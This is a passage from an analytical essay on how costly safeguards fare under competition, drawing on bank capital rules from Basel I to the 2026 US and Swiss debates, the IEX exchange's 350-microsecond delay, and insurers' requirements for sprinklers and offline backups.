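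Capital is a financial buffer, so unlike a manual fallback, it can't help a customer pay for groceries when the bank's computers are down. The bank also lends out the owners' 8 along with the rest instead of keeping it in a vault. But like a standby pump, capital costs the owner money every year and is useful only in a bad year.

### Why banks would rather have less

Suppose the bank in the example earns 5 per cent on its loans and pays 4 per cent on its debt, ignoring wages and taxes. It receives 5 on its 100 of loans, pays 3.68 on its 92 of debt and keeps 1.32, a return of 16.5 per cent on the owners' 8. With 16 of capital and 84 of debt, it would keep 1.64, but the owners' return would fall to about 10 per cent. To restore the 16.5 per cent return, it would have to charge borrowers 6 per cent instead of 5, and a rival with 8 of capital could undercut it.

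Doubling the capital could cost at most that full percentage point. Owners of a safer bank should accept a lower return, because they are less likely to be wiped out, and lenders should charge it less interest. In practice, lenders don't lower their rates enough, because they expect the government to rescue them. Oatley, in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, explains that deposit insurance and implicit guarantees encourage banks to make risky loans at high interest, since society bears the burden if the borrowers default. So part of what a bank gives up by raising more capital is a taxpayer subsidy, and society loses nothing when that subsidy shrinks.

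A bank failure also harms outsiders. Firms that never dealt with the bank lose customers and credit in the recession that follows, while the bank's owners can lose no more than they invested.

### Thin capital before 1988

Banks' capital had been shrinking for decades. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (Amrein, 2024) traces capital as a share of assets in three countries. In the United States, this share declined steadily from the 1960s and dropped fast between 1971 and 1973. The Swiss average halved between 1940 and 1970, although Swiss law had required a minimum since the 1930s.

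Competition was probably only part of the reason. British banks had capital of just 2.4 to 3.0 per cent of their assets between 1945 and 1958, before London had revived as an international financial centre. That figure leaves out money that shareholders had promised but not yet paid, which would add more than two percentage points. Amrein argues that hardly anyone in Britain thought about capital because the country had come through the 1930s without a banking crisis. The owners of Texas power plants similarly had no recent disaster to worry them.

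The Latin American debt crisis began in 1982. According to Oatley, the nine largest American banks had lent Mexico, Argentina and Brazil the equivalent of 140 per cent of their own capital, so losing a little over 70 per cent of those loans would have made them insolvent. The US government wanted to give the International Monetary Fund another $8.4 billion, partly so that the debtor countries could keep paying their debts. Congress agreed, but demanded in return that American banks hold more capital.

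The banks objected that they already faced tough competition from foreign banks, particularly Japanese ones, which operated with much less capital. Congress therefore tied higher requirements at home to an international agreement. This is fairly direct evidence for the competitive argument, because fear of foreign rivals led Congress to make a national safeguard conditional on those rivals facing it too.

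### How supervisors reached 8 per cent

The negotiations took place in the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, had set up in 1974 after a German bank failed. They started badly. In 1984 Paul Volcker, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, suggested a minimum of 5 per cent of all assets, and the other governors turned him down. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a deal of their own, and later that year they extended it to Japan. With three of the largest financial powers already committed, the rest of the committee came to terms by December. (People who want common rules for frontier AI sometimes hope for a similar sequence.)

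The committee published the Basel Accord in July 1988. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, members wanted to halt the erosion of capital standards and remove "a source of competitive inequality" that came from differences between national rules. Bankers and politicians call the second aim a *level playing field*, meaning that rivals bear the same regulatory costs. Oatley thinks this was the main aim, and that governments could have kept their own banks safe without a common rule.

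The Accord set a minimum of 8 per cent, which banks had to reach by the end of 1992. Amrein describes the number as a compromise. The committee had considered 10 per cent in 1985 and 9 per cent in 1987, and most banks already had between 7 and 10 per cent. French and Japanese banks fell short of the levels under discussion, while American and British banks could pass only if the committee counted some of their long-term debt as capital, which it did. Only half of the 8 per cent had to be paid-up shares and disclosed reserves, so the bank in the example, with a full 8 per cent of owners' money, has more than the Accord required.

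### A rule that spread without an enforcer

The Basel Committee's members agree to put its standards into their own law, and national supervisors enforce them. The Committee itself cannot fine a bank or overrule a government. Even so, by September 1993 the Group of Ten's international banks all met the minimum, and virtually every country with such banks eventually adopted it, more than 100 countries by Oatley's count.

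Self-interest probably explains much of the compliance with the minimum. A bank that wanted to operate in New York or London had to satisfy supervisors there, and a bank that fell short of a well-known minimum would have looked weak to its lenders. Since 2012 the committee has also reviewed members' rules and published the results. During the first round of reviews, which lasted until 2016, many countries changed their rules to match the standard more closely. In the selection model, a supervisor that can restrict a bank's business makes f large, even though no world authority exists to impose it.

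### What the minimum failed to prevent

The 8 per cent applied to *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which a safe loan counts for less than a risky one. The Accord gave most loans a weight of 100 per cent, mortgages 50 per cent, loans to banks in rich countries 20 per cent, and loans to those countries' governments zero. A bank therefore needed $8 of capital for every $100 of company loans, $4 for every $100 of mortgages, and none for US government debt.

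Within each class, the weights gave banks a reason to make riskier loans. A loan to an indebted start-up required no more capital than a loan to a company with the best credit rating, and it paid more interest. Banks could also package their better loans into securities and move them off their books, keeping the worse ones. Their capital ratio then looked the same, although the loans they still held were riskier on average. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used for this purpose came to more than a quarter of the total assets of the ten largest American banks. He concludes that the Accord may have made banks less safe. That is hard to establish without knowing how much capital banks would have held without the Accord, but his evidence shows that they can comply with a universal minimum and still escape much of its cost.

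Revising the rules took years, partly because every change helped some countries' banks and hurt others. The committee proposed a second version, Basel II, in 1999 and published it in 2004. It let large banks estimate many of the risks with their own models.

The committee itself says that banks then entered the 2007–09 financial crisis with too little capital for the amount they had borrowed. A rule that binds all banks can still require too little capital, which can leave them all short at once.

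Basel III, the response to the crisis, left the total minimum at 8 per cent but required more of it to be shareholders' money. It also added a buffer above the minimum, and a bank that dips into the buffer must limit its dividends. The last part of the package, from 2017, includes a limit on how far banks can use their own models to reduce their risk-weighted assets. Once the limit is fully in force, a bank's total cannot be less than 72.5 per cent of what the standard formula gives. The United States has yet to adopt this part, which American bankers call the "Basel III endgame".

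### The American revisions from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 the US agencies proposed a strict version of the international rules. They expected it to raise capital requirements by 16 per cent for the bank holding companies it covered, and by 19 per cent for the largest. Banks fought it hard. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve outlined a milder plan that would have raised requirements by 9 per cent for the largest banks, but the agencies never adopted either plan.

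On 19 March 2026, US banking agencies issued three proposals that replaced the 2023 plan (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) says that total capital in the banking system would "modestly decrease". Requirements would fall modestly for large banks and moderately for smaller ones.

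Press reports differ on how much capital requirements would fall for the largest banks. Roland's figure of 4.8 per cent, in *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks* (2026), includes changes to the Federal Reserve's stress tests that were still pending at the time. Roundtable Weekly's *Federal Regulators Release Revised Basel III Endgame Proposal* (2026) puts the cut at 2.4 per cent, and the stress test changes may explain the difference. The table applies each plan to a bank that must now hold 8 of capital against its 100 of loans.

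| American plan | Change for the largest banks | Capital needed per 100 of loans |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | +19% | 9.5 |
| September 2024 | +9% | 8.7 |
| March 2026 | −2.4% or −4.8% | 7.8 or 7.6 |

The cut from today's level is small, but dropping the increase planned in 2023 leaves this bank needing almost 2 less than under the original plan.

On 30 September the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to finalise the stress-test changes, which include averaging each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The capital rules were still unfinished on 1 December, when Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress to expect them shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

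### London and Brussels wait for Washington

In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, delayed Britain's version of the final Basel package by a year, to January 2027, because it wanted to see what the United States would do. Britain had already moved the date twice. Later in 2025 the authority proposed delaying one part, the rules on banks' own models of trading risk, until 2028.

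The European Union applied most of the package from January 2025, but the European Commission postponed the rules on trading to January 2026 and then to January 2027. Each time it cited the need for EU banks to compete on equal terms with banks elsewhere. EU law allowed it to postpone the rules if other large jurisdictions diverged.

Britain and the EU began delaying before the United States had proposed any cut, so they were reacting to American hesitation. That makes the Basel minimum look rather fragile, since one large member could slow the others by failing to act. The level playing field, which in the 1980s had been an argument for raising everybody's standards to a common minimum, was now an argument for waiting until the slowest large member moved.

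The EU went ahead with the rules on ordinary lending but delayed those on trading, the business that banks can most easily shift to New York. A German firm that needs a loan usually borrows from a nearby bank, while a large investor can trade bonds with a bank in any financial centre. This roughly matches the competitive argument, under which pressure should be strongest where customers can most easily go abroad.

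Foreign competition explains much less of what happened in the United States. In their announcement, the agencies gave other reasons for the changes and promised larger reductions to smaller banks, most of which have few or no foreign rivals. Some of these banks do compete with domestic mortgage companies that take no deposits and are not covered by the Basel rules. Wiener (2026), in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, argues that the new rules would reopen the mortgage market to banks, which had sidelined it. Even a rule that binds every bank in the world can leave out some of their competitors, and banks similarly objected in the 1990s that stricter rules would not cover other financial firms.

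### Whether the loosening corrects an excess

The agencies argue that they tightened the rules a great deal after the financial crisis and have since learned which parts do little for safety. The largest banks now have to calculate their capital requirements in two ways, and the new plan would keep only one. Lower requirements for mortgages would bring the rules closer to the real risk of those loans, and banks could lend more. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) emphasises the aim of increasing lending. Capital would also remain far higher than before the crisis. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve found that the biggest banks could withstand a severe recession, according to Law360's *Big Banks Clear Fed Stress Tests Amid Capital Rule Overhaul*.

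These are reasonable points, and a safeguard can cost more than it is worth. But the stress tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because they only show that banks would survive the recession the regulator imagined. The Texas grid operator also had a worst-case scenario, and the February 2021 storm was much worse.

The example bank helps show why the dispute is hard to settle. Each extra 1 of capital costs it at most 0.125 a year, the difference between paying owners 16.5 per cent and lenders 4 per cent. Suppose a banking crisis costs society 50 for every 100 of loans, a made-up figure. The extra capital is then worth having if it cuts the yearly chance of a crisis by a quarter of a percentage point, say from 2 per cent to 1.75. That would mean a crisis every 57 years on average instead of every 50, a difference nobody could detect within a working lifetime. Regulators therefore have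 to rely on models and judgement, and they tend to relax both as the last crisis recedes.

### How well the minimum has held

Countries have not responded to one another's capital cuts with deeper cuts of their own. If the five-step argument applied fully to capital, they should do so until banks everywhere had as little capital as in the 1970s. Britain and the EU postponed increases and kept the rules they already had. The American agencies present their plan as completing Basel III, and no large member has renounced the minimum.

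Large banks also commonly keep more capital than they must, partly because a bank that falls into its buffer has to limit dividends. Since the rule itself accounts for part of this margin, the margin is weaker evidence against the argument than the fact that most banks already had 7 to 10 per cent before the Accord. National supervisors, lenders and the banks' own caution had kept capital near the new minimum without an international agreement, though the committee had good reason to fear that capital would keep falling.

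The minimum has therefore been fairly stable for almost forty years, but additions to it have been much less stable. Supervisors tighten the rules after a crisis, when voters are angry and banks cannot easily object. They then spend the next decade arguing over the details, and the last and least familiar parts of the package are the easiest to delay. Competition between countries adds to this cycle, which would probably exist anyway.

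### Switzerland moves the other way

Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, collapsed in March 2023, although it had reported capital well above the international minimum a few weeks earlier. Its larger rival UBS took it over in a government-arranged rescue. This left Switzerland with a single global bank, whose balance sheet is larger than the country's annual output.

Switzerland put the final Basel package into force in January 2025 without waiting for Britain or the United States, and its government now wants to go further. The dispute is over the foreign subsidiaries of UBS's Swiss parent bank. The parent must now back about 45 per cent of their value with shareholders' money, and it can cover another 17 per cent with bonds that absorb losses in a crisis. If a subsidiary worth 100 became worthless, this funding would cover only 62 of the loss, and the other 38 would have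 to come from the capital that protects the rest of the bank.

The government asked for 100 per cent backing, so that shareholders rather than taxpayers would bear such losses. On 23 September 2026 the upper house of parliament rejected that by 23 votes to 22, then chose 90 per cent by 29 to 16. UBS had campaigned for a weaker rule, requiring at least 50 per cent in shareholders' money and allowing bonds for the rest, and said the 90 per cent rule would do lasting damage to its competitiveness, according to trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026).

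The bill is not yet law. On 24 November a committee of the lower house backed 90 per cent by 13 votes to 12, with the minority preferring 80 (Bilanz, *Nationalratskommission bestätigt dickeren UBS-Kapitalpuffer*, 2026). The full house is due to debate the bill in December. If it chooses a different figure, the two houses will probably have to settle the matter in spring 2027, and opponents could still force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures. The banking lobby attacked the committee's decision the same day and warned of consequences far beyond UBS (*Swiss Bankers Association makes urgent appeal to National Council*, 2026). Even the version that UBS preferred is stricter than the present rule, whereas the United States is loosening its rules.

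EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries* (2026) reports UBS's estimate that the 90 per cent rule would require about $16 billion of extra capital. Other measures and the requirements that followed from the takeover would bring the total to $33 billion. UBS puts the yearly cost of that total at about $2.5 billion, or roughly 7.6 cents per dollar of capital, though it has a strong incentive to overestimate.

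Switzerland can act alone partly because UBS is so large compared with the country that Switzerland would suffer much of the damage if the bank failed. The Swiss also remember the recent collapse of Credit Suisse. And the rule doesn't put UBS at a disadvantage in competing for Swiss customers against smaller domestic banks that have few or no foreign subsidiaries to fund. UBS's complaint is about competing with rivals abroad, especially those on Wall Street.

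Unlike a Swedish grocery, however, a bank can move abroad. In September the investment firm Artisan Partners, whose clients held more than 60 million UBS shares, urged the board to take the bank out of Switzerland. Reuters reported that UBS was preparing options that could include moving its headquarters or merging with another lender, but UBS has not confirmed the report. Its shares fell only slightly on the day of the committee's vote, according to *Lex UBS* (2026), though investors may have expected the result. Leaving might save less than Artisan hopes, because any country that accepted UBS would also take on the risk of having to rescue it, and might well require more capital too.

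## A stock exchange that is slow on purpose

The Investors Exchange (IEX) makes every incoming order wait 350 microseconds, about a third of a millisecond, yet its share of American stock trading has grown since 2016. This growth is surprising because many traders pay a great deal for speed, and a stockbroker who dislikes an exchange can send the next order to another one. UBS, by contrast, would have to move its headquarters to escape Swiss capital rules.

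Judge Rosenbaum (2026) explains in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* that the delay comes from a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable. Light takes about 300 microseconds to travel through the coil, and the rest of the connection adds the remaining delay. IEX added the coil deliberately to protect traders from faster traders, and it would not help in a breakdown.

### One trade, microsecond by microsecond

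Suppose an investor has a standing offer on IEX to sell 1,000 shares at $50.00, and the price of the same share rises to $50.02 on another exchange. News of the change takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. During that time the offer on IEX is out of date, and a trader with a very fast connection tries to buy at $50.00 and resell at $50.02. Rosenbaum calls this *latency arbitrage* (latency is the time a message takes to arrive).

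In the timetable below, the journey times are made up but realistic. The fast trader has a quicker line than IEX does.

| Microseconds after the price moves | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The price on the other exchange rises to $50.02, and the fast trader sends IEX an order to buy at $50.00 |
| 200 | The order reaches IEX's coil |
| 250 | News of the new price reaches IEX's computers, which do not receive it through the coil |
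| 260 | IEX raises the investor's offer to $50.02 |
| 550 | The order leaves the coil and finds nothing for sale at $50.00 |

Without the coil, the order would have arrived 60 microseconds before IEX changed the price, and the fast trader would have made $20 before fees at the investor's expense.

The coil helps only because IEX also updates the price of the investor's order for her. Her own messages go through the coil too. If her computer learned of the new price after 250 microseconds and replied at once, her correction would take effect after 600, which is 50 microseconds too late.

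### Who gains and who loses

The direct gain goes to people who leave offers standing on the exchange. Many are market makers, firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn money from the gap between their two prices. A market maker that expects faster traders to trade at its old prices before it can update them protects itself by widening that gap or offering fewer shares. Ordinary investors then get worse prices, even though they aren't competing on speed.

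Fast traders lose a source of nearly riskless profit. A slower buyer whose order arrives just as IEX changes a price will also miss the old price, but this should be rare. IEX has shown that 24 per cent of the trading on its stock exchange took place in the 0.007 per cent of the day when its software detected that a price was about to change. That is about 1.6 seconds of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. Few people could time an order to those moments without equipment built for the purpose.

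### What the races cost

Rosenbaum cites an estimate from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that latency arbitrage costs investors around $5 billion a year in one part of the world's securities markets. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill's *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), the research behind the estimate, uses messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over about nine weeks in 2015. Unlike ordinary trading records, these include failed messages, which show who tried to trade at the same price as the successful trader but arrived too late.

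They found about one race a minute in a typical large company's shares. Races usually lasted between 5 and 10 microseconds and made up roughly a fifth of all trading. The cost was only about £4 for every £100,000 of shares traded, but they calculated that ending the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17 per cent. The $5 billion figure assumes that other stock markets resemble London's, so it is much less certain than the British results.

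Faster technology does not seem to reduce the profit from trading first. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim examined price gaps between a share-index future in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. The typical gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. Each firm had to spend more to make the same profit. All the firms would have been better off if they had agreed to stop, but any firm that stopped alone would have lost every race to trade on a gap.

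An exchange could end the races for its own customers, but *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) explains why established exchanges have little reason to do so. Exchanges compete so hard on trading fees that they earn very little from matching buyers with sellers. They make their money by selling fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. An exchange that made speed useless might win trading from its rivals, because investors would get better prices there. But if the rivals copied it, they would all lose most of their income from data feeds and computer space.

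Budish and his co-authors favour a different remedy from IEX's, a rapid series of auctions in which arriving slightly sooner gives no advantage, but their reasoning also applies to a delay. It differs from the five-step argument, in which a firm loses customers by keeping a safeguard. Here a safeguard may attract customers, and established firms avoid it because they profit from the danger it would reduce. A new exchange has no income from speed to protect, though larger rivals may copy its idea before it recovers its costs.

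### Permission to be slow

IEX began as a private trading venue and handled about 1 to 1.5 per cent of American share trading before it became a full exchange in June 2016. Some investors chose the delay, but not many. IEX's share in that period is the best evidence of what customers wanted when no rule directed orders to it.

To become an exchange on equal terms with the others, IEX needed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, to reconsider a rule from 2005. Rule 611, the "trade-through rule", protects the best price each exchange displays. If IEX displays shares for sale at $50.00, another exchange may not fill a buyer's order at $50.01. It must send the order to IEX or return it to the broker. But the rule protects only prices available "immediately", and in 2005 the SEC had said that this excluded any deliberate delay.

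Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and several high-speed trading firms fought IEX's application. The law firm Gibson Dunn argued in a letter that even a very short deliberate delay contradicted the plain meaning of "immediate". Hudson River Trading, a high-speed firm, objected that a thousandth of a second was negligible only to a human trader and was more than ten times as long as most exchanges took to respond.

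The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS* (2016) sided with IEX. The SEC had written the rule in 2005 to exclude trading floors where people took several seconds to answer, and nobody was then considering delays of microseconds. It decided to allow deliberate delays too short to impair fair and efficient access to an exchange's prices, noting that traders already faced delays of less than a thousandth of a second because of distance and equipment.

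At first IEX adjusted prices in this way only for orders it did not display to the public. In 2020 the SEC let it do the same for displayed orders. Citadel Securities, a large market maker and high-speed trader, sued to stop the change and lost in 2022.

IEX grew slowly for years. Markets Media's *IEX Moves Toward Q1 2026 Launch for Options Exchange* put its share of American stock trading at just over 2.5 per cent in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it had reached 4.3 per cent, according to IEX, which is the figure to compare with the 1 to 1.5 per cent before 2016. IEX gives more prominence to a figure of 8.6 per cent, which excludes the roughly half of all trading that takes place away from exchanges. *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026), from the rival exchange group Cboe, reports that IEX's share fell noticeably in June.

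The length of the delay did not change in those ten years, so it cannot explain why most of the growth came at the end. Displayed trading on IEX grew more than fivefold between June 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. Because Rule 611 protects only displayed prices, the rule may have contributed to that growth, but better software or lower fees may have too.

### Few exchanges copied it

If a delay attracts customers, other exchanges should adopt one. NYSE American, a small exchange in the same group as the New York Stock Exchange, introduced a 350-microsecond delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019. Its parent company sold fast data and connections at larger exchanges, so it probably had less reason than IEX to keep a delay.

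Cboe wanted to go further at its EDGA exchange. It planned a delay of four thousandths of a second for orders that accept a posted price, but no delay for traders changing prices they had posted. The SEC rejected the plan in 2020 because Cboe had not shown that it avoided unfair discrimination between traders. Regulation therefore helped IEX's delay survive but blocked Cboe's.

### Citadel's challenge to the options exchange

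IEX then proposed using the same delay for options, contracts that give the buyer the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. American exchanges list about 1.5 million options on some 11,000 shares and similar securities. When one share price moves, a market maker may have to correct hundreds or thousands of option prices at once, and a fast trader needs to find only one that is still wrong.

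On 18 September 2025 the SEC approved the plan in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2025). MEMX (2025), a rival exchange, had objected to "maybe quotations", prices that brokers would have to pursue but might not get. Citadel, which handles about 30 per cent of American trading in options on shares, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the approval. Citadel's lawyer, Eugene Scalia, told the judges that the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026).

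He had a point about the asymmetry. IEX cancels or corrects an old price when it would cost the market maker money, but leaves it alone when the error favours the market maker. Other traders cannot get this protection for their own orders. Citadel added that brokers could not avoid the arrangement, because a separate rule for options also directs orders to the best displayed price.

The court rejected the challenge on 29 May 2026. Rosenbaum accepted the SEC's view that market makers deserve special protection because they must keep offering prices on many options and they supply more than 99 per cent of the standing offers. If they face less risk, they can offer everyone better prices. IEX expected to step in during less than 0.001 per cent of the trading day on average, or about a quarter of a second, although for some options this could reach 0.2 per cent, or about 47 seconds.

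Citadel had also argued that other exchanges could not compete with one that protected market maker prices in this way. The court answered that IEX had used almost the same method in stocks for years and still had only about 3 per cent of the market.

The ruling is better evidence that the delay is legal than that it works. The judges had to decide only whether the SEC had been reasonable, and they expressly left open whether its reading of the evidence was the best one. Much of that evidence came from interested parties. One market maker said it spent at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses to faster traders, and another, Volant Trading, said the cost of keeping up had driven it out of the business. Eight pension funds and other investors also complained about the cost. IEX had no trading data from its options exchange, which had not yet opened. The exchange opened on 2 October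 2026, according to OCC (2026), which clears American options trades, so better option prices are still a forecast.

### How much the trade-through rule helps

No law requires an exchange to slow down, and nearly all of IEX's rivals have no delay. IEX therefore counts against the claim that a costly safeguard can survive only if everyone is required to keep it. In the selection model, w is the extra that buyers will pay, and here it comes from customers who prefer the slow exchange.

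But IEX has not had to rely on customers' preferences alone, because under Rule 611 it also receives orders from people who would never have chosen it, whenever it displays the best price. This matters a great deal to a small exchange, because investors have little reason to post offers where few buyers look, and the shortage of offers gives buyers little reason to start looking. The rule gives the first investors to post offers some assurance that buyers will come.

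In June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the trade-through rule, so there may soon be a test of how much IEX depends on it. *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (SEC, 2026) argues that fast links between markets have made the rule unnecessary, and that it has encouraged too many exchanges to open. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that a senior SEC official expects the rule to end in the first quarter of 2027. SEC staff were still meeting trading firms about it in mid-November.

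Parker Poe's *SEC Proposal to Rescind Trade-Through Rule Garners Strong Response From Exchanges* (2026) reports that the New York Stock Exchange supports repealing the trade-through rule, arguing that protection rewards exchanges that may add little. Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule* reports that Citadel wants to keep the rule. Skadden's *A New Era for Equity Market Structure* (2026) warns that smaller exchanges could face more competitive pressure without it.

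Brokers would still have a general duty to seek the best terms for their customers, so they would still have to consider a good price on IEX. But they could give more weight to speed, or to the chance that a displayed price will have changed by the time an order arrives, and both would count against IEX. The repeal would not apply to options, which have their own rule (Morrison Foerster, 2026). If IEX's share of stock trading then fell sharply while its options exchange kept growing, that would suggest the rule had mattered more to its share than customers' liking for the delay. If its share held up, the case for customer demand would be much stronger than it is now.

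### Why customers can judge this safeguard

Even a clear success for IEX would be weak evidence about hand-operated pumps, because an investor who posts an offer on IEX both accepts the delay and gets the protection. She can also check whether the protection is worth having. If she sells 1,000 shares at $50.00 and the price is $50.02 a moment later, she has missed $20. After a few thousand trades, her broker can compare how often this happens on IEX and on a faster exchange, and send the next order to whichever has done better.

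Buyers of a manual fallback have no such record. Residents of a town whose pumps fail once in fifty years cannot compare suppliers by results, even if they have a choice. Much of the benefit also goes to people who never agreed to pay for it, and a buyer who does pay may get none. In the Texas freeze, a household paying extra for electricity from a well-insulated plant would still have lost power if the utility had to cut off the line it shared with other customers.

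## Insurers' requirements for sprinklers, offline backups and AI

The owner of a single factory can hardly learn from experience whether fire protection is worth the money, because most factories go decades without a serious fire. An insurer that covers a thousand factories pays for several serious fires every year, so it can compare protected factories with unprotected ones and set each owner's premium accordingly.

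Suppose a factory has a 1 per cent chance each year of a fire that does 10 million in damage, an average loss of 100,000 a year. A safeguard that costs 50,000 a year cuts the chance to 0.2 per cent and the average loss to 20,000. It is worth having, because it saves an average of 80,000 a year. But without insurance, an owner who buys it has higher costs than a rival who does nothing, in every year without a fire. If both buy insurance and the insurer takes the full 80,000 off her premium, her costs are 30,000 a year lower than the rival's from the first year. She would still be ahead if the safeguard cost anything less than 80,000 a year.

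This discount is d in the selection model. It mostly replaces the owner's avoided loss, because the insurer now pays for the fire with money from its other customers. Whitney (1906) points out in *The Conflagration Hazard* that policyholders insure one another, while the company manages the transaction. If a thousand unprotected factories buy cover, about ten burn each year, so each owner pays 100,000 plus a share of the insurer's expenses and profit.

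Insurance discourages safeguards if the insurer charges every factory the same. An owner who spends 50,000 on a safeguard gets nothing back, since the insurer would have paid for the damage anyway. The zoologist Maynard Metcalf complained in 1916 that fire insurance had "removed the individual motive for fire prevention", as quoted in an economic history article from the Richmond Fed, one of the US regional central banks.

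### How the factory mutuals spread sprinklers

Zachariah Allen, who owned a woollen mill in Rhode Island, had the same complaint in 1835. Insurers were raising rates for all mill owners, whatever their record of fires, according to Hagley's *Here's a Vault post for all the savvy shoppers out there*. Allen had installed fire doors and other protection, and he asked his insurer for a lower premium. The insurer refused. He then founded a mutual, an insurance company that its policyholders own, with other owners who took fire prevention seriously. It accepted only well-protected factories and returned unused premiums to its members, as FM's *Our history* explains. (FM is the company that grew out of these mutuals.)

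Edward Atkinson, who ran the Boston Manufacturers Mutual from 1878, gives the fullest account of what followed in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (1900). He reports that the early mutuals charged about three quarters of what ordinary insurers charged for the same property. Around 1850 he asked the president of a prosperous Boston company whether it would insure cotton mills. The president said it would insure them "to burn up at a very low rate", but not against loss by fire at any rate.

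For decades the mutuals inspected mills irregularly, about once a year. Atkinson introduced quarterly inspections and cancelled the policies of mills that he could not bring up to standard. He also tabulated the causes of past fires and found that broken lanterns were a leading cause, a pattern that a single owner would have had too few fires to notice. His inspectors could not find one safe lantern in use, and it took five years to develop one that was cheap enough for mills.

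Many mills already had perforated pipes along their ceilings, but somebody had to open a valve by hand to let the water in. Dana (1919), in *Automatic Sprinkler Protection*, describes an 1884 fire in Fall River, Massachusetts, that spread to the valve tower before anyone could reach the valves. An automatic sprinkler has a plug of solder that melts in the heat and releases water only where the fire is. The automatic sprinkler was the better safeguard in this case, though people still had to look after it.

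In 1880 Atkinson told his fellow insurers that they must make automatic sprinklers a condition of cover, "cost what it might". Some doubted that sprinklers worked, and two firmly opposed them. No law required sprinklers, but more than half the installation work was done within ten years and all of it within twenty.

Ordinary insurers moved more slowly than the mutuals. A committee of their national board praised an automatic sprinkler in 1875, but the insurers did little about it for ten years. The mutuals may have gone first because the owners who paid for sprinklers also received the savings. Dana, who managed an inspection bureau for insurers, thought premium discounts were the most powerful reason sprinklers spread.

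### What the sprinklers saved

In its first fifty years, the Boston company lost an average of 16.5 cents a year to fire for every $100 of property it insured. Atkinson expected this to fall to 10 cents or less now that all the mills had sprinklers. The company charged about $1.00 per $100 in its first policies and about 85 cents in 1878, before returning the unused part of the premiums. According to Atkinson, by 1883 a protected mill cost much less to insure than the average church, school or hospital. The property insured by all the factory mutuals grew from less than $200 million in 1878 to about $1 billion in 1900, so well-protected mills were hardly losing out to cheaper rivals.

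Atkinson was praising his own company, and the 10 cents was a forecast. The mutuals also changed the lighting, oils and roofs of their mills, so not all the savings came from sprinklers. But sprinklers could still have been worth buying. They cost about 1 per cent of a mill's value, or $1 per $100. A saving of 6.5 cents a year would repay that in about 15 years, ignoring interest, and owners also avoided losing customers while they rebuilt.

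Owners who paid higher premiums recovered the cost of sprinklers sooner. Frederick Moore, who headed a department at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company in 1909, wrote in *Fire Protection with Automatic Sprinklers* that the saving on premiums often repaid the whole cost in four or five years. He also had a record of 8,942 fires in buildings with sprinklers, which put out 5,791 of the fires without help and were practically useless in 483. Nearly half of the failures happened because somebody had shut off the water or the system was faulty or incomplete. Workers shut off a section for repairs and forgot to turn it back on, or whitewashed the sprinkler heads along with the ceiling.

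Insurers therefore had to keep inspecting, which cost 4 to 5 per cent of the premiums on the buildings they visited. Competition discouraged this spending, because one insurer's inspections made a building safer for every other insurer that covered it, and a company that skipped them could charge less. Insurers solved this problem by setting up shared bureaus, each with 20 to 50 member companies that all received the inspection reports.

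Inspectors were better at getting owners to buy equipment than at making sure it worked. Makers of bad fire hose advised mill owners to hang up cheap hose to satisfy the inspectors. Atkinson considered a trained fire crew at the mill one of the most vital safeguards and one of the hardest to get, because owners relied on the town's firefighters instead. In one of his company's worst fires, an undrilled crew disabled the mill's whole fire apparatus while trying to start it. An insurer that wanted factories to keep manual fallbacks would have the same difficulty, because an inspector can count valves in an afternoon but has to watch a drill to learn whether anyone can work them.

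### Backups and passwords after the ransomware losses

Ransomware is software that scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays. JD Supra's *Increased Ransomware Claims Have Led to Increased Underwriting Scrutiny* reports that ransomware claims rose after 2020 and that insurers began to examine how well their customers protected themselves. Sophos, which sells security software, reports in *What is cyber insurance* that most insurers now treat several safeguards as non-negotiable, including multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and a secure offline backup, a copy of the firm's data that attackers on its network cannot reach.

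Multi-factor authentication makes a break-in less likely, while an offline backup makes it less expensive. The backup is a form of redundancy, and it most resembles the manual fallbacks in the other cases because it is useful only after the normal system has failed. Dark Reading's *Cyber Insurance* reports that the insurer Corvus found companies with robust backups were about 2.4 times less likely to need to pay a ransom.

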